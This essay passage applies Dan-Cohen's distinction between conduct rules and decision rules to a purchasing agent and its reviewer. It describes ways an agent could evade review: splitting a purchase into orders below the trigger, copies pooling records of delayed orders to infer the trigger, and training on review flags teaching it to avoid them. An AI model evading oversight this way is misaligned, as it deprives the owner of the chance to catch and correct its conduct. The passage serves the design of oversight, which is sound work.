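The operator can tell the agent how to behave without telling it how reviewers look for misbehaviour. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen drew a similar distinction in criminal law between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which guide the officials who judge people's conduct. He took the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to punish thieves are separate laws addressed to different people.

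Dan-Cohen imagined the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that each group heard only its own rules. His example was duress, when someone commits a crime under a serious threat. It seems unfair to punish such a person, but people who know that judges will excuse them may give in to threats too easily. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could tell the public never to commit the crime and tell judges to be merciful. In real life, some people learn the judges' rule and behave differently because of it.

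Applied to the purchasing agent, the two kinds of rule might be:

- **For the agent:** "Treat orders that meet one need as a single purchase. If they total more than $500, ask for approval, even if each order is smaller."
- **For the reviewer:** "Check accounts with three or more orders to one seller within 48 hours, totalling more than $500."

An agent that knows only its own rule has to ask before buying $900 of chairs, even if it splits the purchase into several orders. If it also knew the reviewer's rule, it would know that two $450 orders would go unnoticed. The agent's rule reflects the purpose of the limit, while the reviewer's rule is only a rough way of finding cases to review.

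The two rules must still lead to compatible results. Dan-Cohen observes that people rarely complain when officials are more lenient than the public rule, since they don't mind escaping an expected punishment. But the owner would complain if the secret rule were stricter than the agent's. Suppose the agent buys napkins, gloves and a mop from one seller in three orders that total $520. The orders meet three separate needs and break no rule the agent was given, so the reviewer should release them. A secret rule that blocked them automatically would punish the owner for something her agent was free to do.

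This arrangement favours telling the agent both limits, the rule against splitting, and the fact that reviews exist. Not telling it about the reviews would probably change its purchases very little, but would make it a worse source of information for the owner. Telling it everything, including what triggers a review, makes sense only if that knowledge wouldn't help someone evade review, as when the operator picks orders at random.

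The main objection to keeping the trigger secret is that agents may work it out. Dan-Cohen himself noted that people might guess officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions. An operator may run thousands of copies of an agent, and if they share records of which orders were delayed, they could work out the trigger much faster than one shopper could. Delaying only a few orders, and never giving the trigger as the reason, would slow this down.

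He also wondered about officials who leave their room and rejoin the public, and suggested, not very seriously, a device at the door that would make them forget. Separate copies of a model come closer to this than people can, because a copy that reviews orders shares no information with the copy that places them unless somebody connects the two. But if the same model does both jobs, the copy that places orders may guess the review rule because it would have chosen a similar one.

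A model that trusts what others tell it is also a risky reviewer. Ramp asked separate models to decide whether a coding agent should get more budget, and gave them a recommendation from a supposed colleague. GPT-5.4 Mini made the right decision 98 percent of the time when the advice was good and 6 percent of the time when it was bad. A reviewing model should therefore check the orders before it reads the purchasing agent's explanation.

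Training could teach an agent to avoid triggering a secret rule even if nobody reveals it. If a developer uses the operator's flags to score the next version of the agent, that version may learn to avoid whatever causes a flag, including the three-order pattern, without learning to ask for approval. To reduce this risk, the developer could have people examine the whole purchase and score the agent on whether it followed its own rule. The developer could also keep some review rules out of training.

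If the trigger leaks anyway, the owner loses some chance of discovering that her agent splits orders, but the $2,000 cap still holds.
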